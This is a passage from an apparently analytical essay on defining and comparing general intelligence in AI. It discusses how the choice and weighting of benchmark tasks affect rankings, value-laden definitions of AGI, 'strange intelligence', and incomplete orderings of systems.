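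The proportion also depends on how the examiner divides up the tasks. If negotiation is one of 100 tasks, a system that is superhuman at everything except negotiation is superhuman at 99 per cent of them. If the examiner replaces that task with 20 kinds of negotiation, the proportion falls to 99 out of 119, or 83 per cent. Near-copies of an answer changed the Borda count in a similar way. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes methods that use the similarity between benchmarks to limit the influence of duplicates. These methods prevent the crudest distortions, but someone still has to decide what makes two tasks similar.

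### Who chooses the tasks

The company Artificial Analysis selects the benchmarks in its published index and sets their weights. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that all such choices depend on what somebody considers valuable. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health, so calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it.

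Definitions of AGI differ in which tasks they leave out. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which implies that other work counts for less. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks, whereas Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could go into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Models at the time were weak at arithmetic and factual accuracy, so Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were treating both as less important.

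Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. They can offer one without claiming it is the only correct one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that these three purposes may call for different standards. That seems right, since somebody worried about cyberattacks would want a list that gives hacking a lot of weight, while somebody following progress in education might leave hacking out.

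Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept value judgements as part of a definition, but want people to state them openly and to let more of those affected help make them. These judgements don't make every comparison arbitrary. If one system is ahead of another on every task in a long and varied list, it will be ahead on any selection from that list. The choice of tasks can change which system ranks higher only when each system is better than the other at some tasks.

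Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions by what they cover: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They want AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and also do useful things we can't. This avoids rewarding a machine for imitating human limitations. But deciding what counts as "important" requires an objective, just as deciding what counted as "domains of interest" did.

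People with a stake in the result often choose the tasks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found that evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on performing tasks, and not under definitions based on levels, psychological tests or how efficiently a system learns new skills. The task-based definition let whoever was making the claim choose the tasks, so a company could get the verdict it wanted by choosing a suitable list.

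Aguilera Briones's remedy is to fix the range of tasks before seeing the results and to apply any later changes only to future claims. He also wants a public record of who wrote a definition, who benefits from how it classifies systems, who certifies that a system has met it and who may revise it. He grades each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, such as whether it can be turned into a test, and refuses to combine the grades into one score. Two definitions can therefore remain unranked against each other, as A and C do. He did all the grading himself and acknowledges that no one has yet tested whether others would reach the same grades.

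### Strange intelligence

Some philosophers would give up the single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do this across a broad range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to divide them into types and weight them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that whatever score one model of general intelligence gives a system, there will always be another model that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

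A single scale would be less arbitrary if abilities rose and fell together, because different weights would then give similar results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that abilities do this even in humans and other animals, and expect it even less in AI. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns we are not used to. An image classifier may label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On their view, this mistake reveals a blind spot, much as optical illusions reveal ours, and doesn't place the classifier far below us, as it would if intelligence were a single quantity. For the same reason, a machine's high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has the broader abilities that such a score may indicate in a person.

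*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places this dispute within a wider one. Realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity by which all systems can be ranked. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each suited to its circumstances, and that ranking them makes no sense. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, which works well on open sand but would work badly in a forest. Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then so does every surviving species, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

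An incomplete ordering avoids that problem without requiring a single scale. It can leave the ant and a forest animal unranked relative to each other and still place both above an animal that gets lost everywhere. A strict pluralist would object that the ant and the forest animal face different problems, so they have no common list of tasks for comparison. This objection is weaker for AI systems, because people often give several of them the same task to choose between them.

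A natural reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that a large enough lead makes the weights irrelevant, since nobody needs an agreed theory of intelligence to rank a person above a goldfish. This is nearly true when systems are ranked by a weighted average. A is ahead of C by 4 on the first two objectives and behind by 3 on safety, so C wins if safety has more than 4/7 of the weight. If the scale had no upper limit and A were ahead by 400 on the first two objectives, C would win only if safety had more than 400/403 of the weight, which is over 99 per cent. But the larger lead does not help A under the worst-case criterion, where it still loses 2 to 5, or with a buyer who cares only about safety. On some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, a large lead is also impossible.

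The reply is decisive only if the leading system is at least as good as the others on every objective in the set. The weights then don't affect which system ranks first, even if its lead is small. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't expect this to happen, because they think people will keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two are built differently. This prediction about technology doesn't follow from their argument about scales, and it could be false. A machine that was weak at a task might learn to do it well, or pass it to another program that already could.

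Goldfeder and colleagues give a reason to expect some machines to remain specialists. With limited resources, a system can usually do better at a few tasks by concentrating on them than by spreading its resources over many. But a generalist can lose to the best specialists and still beat every human. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, is poor at chess by computer standards, and that it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. A general system could therefore be much weaker than the best chess program and still defeat him easily. Two such systems might each dominate every team of human experts yet remain unranked against each other, if one were better at medicine and the other at law.
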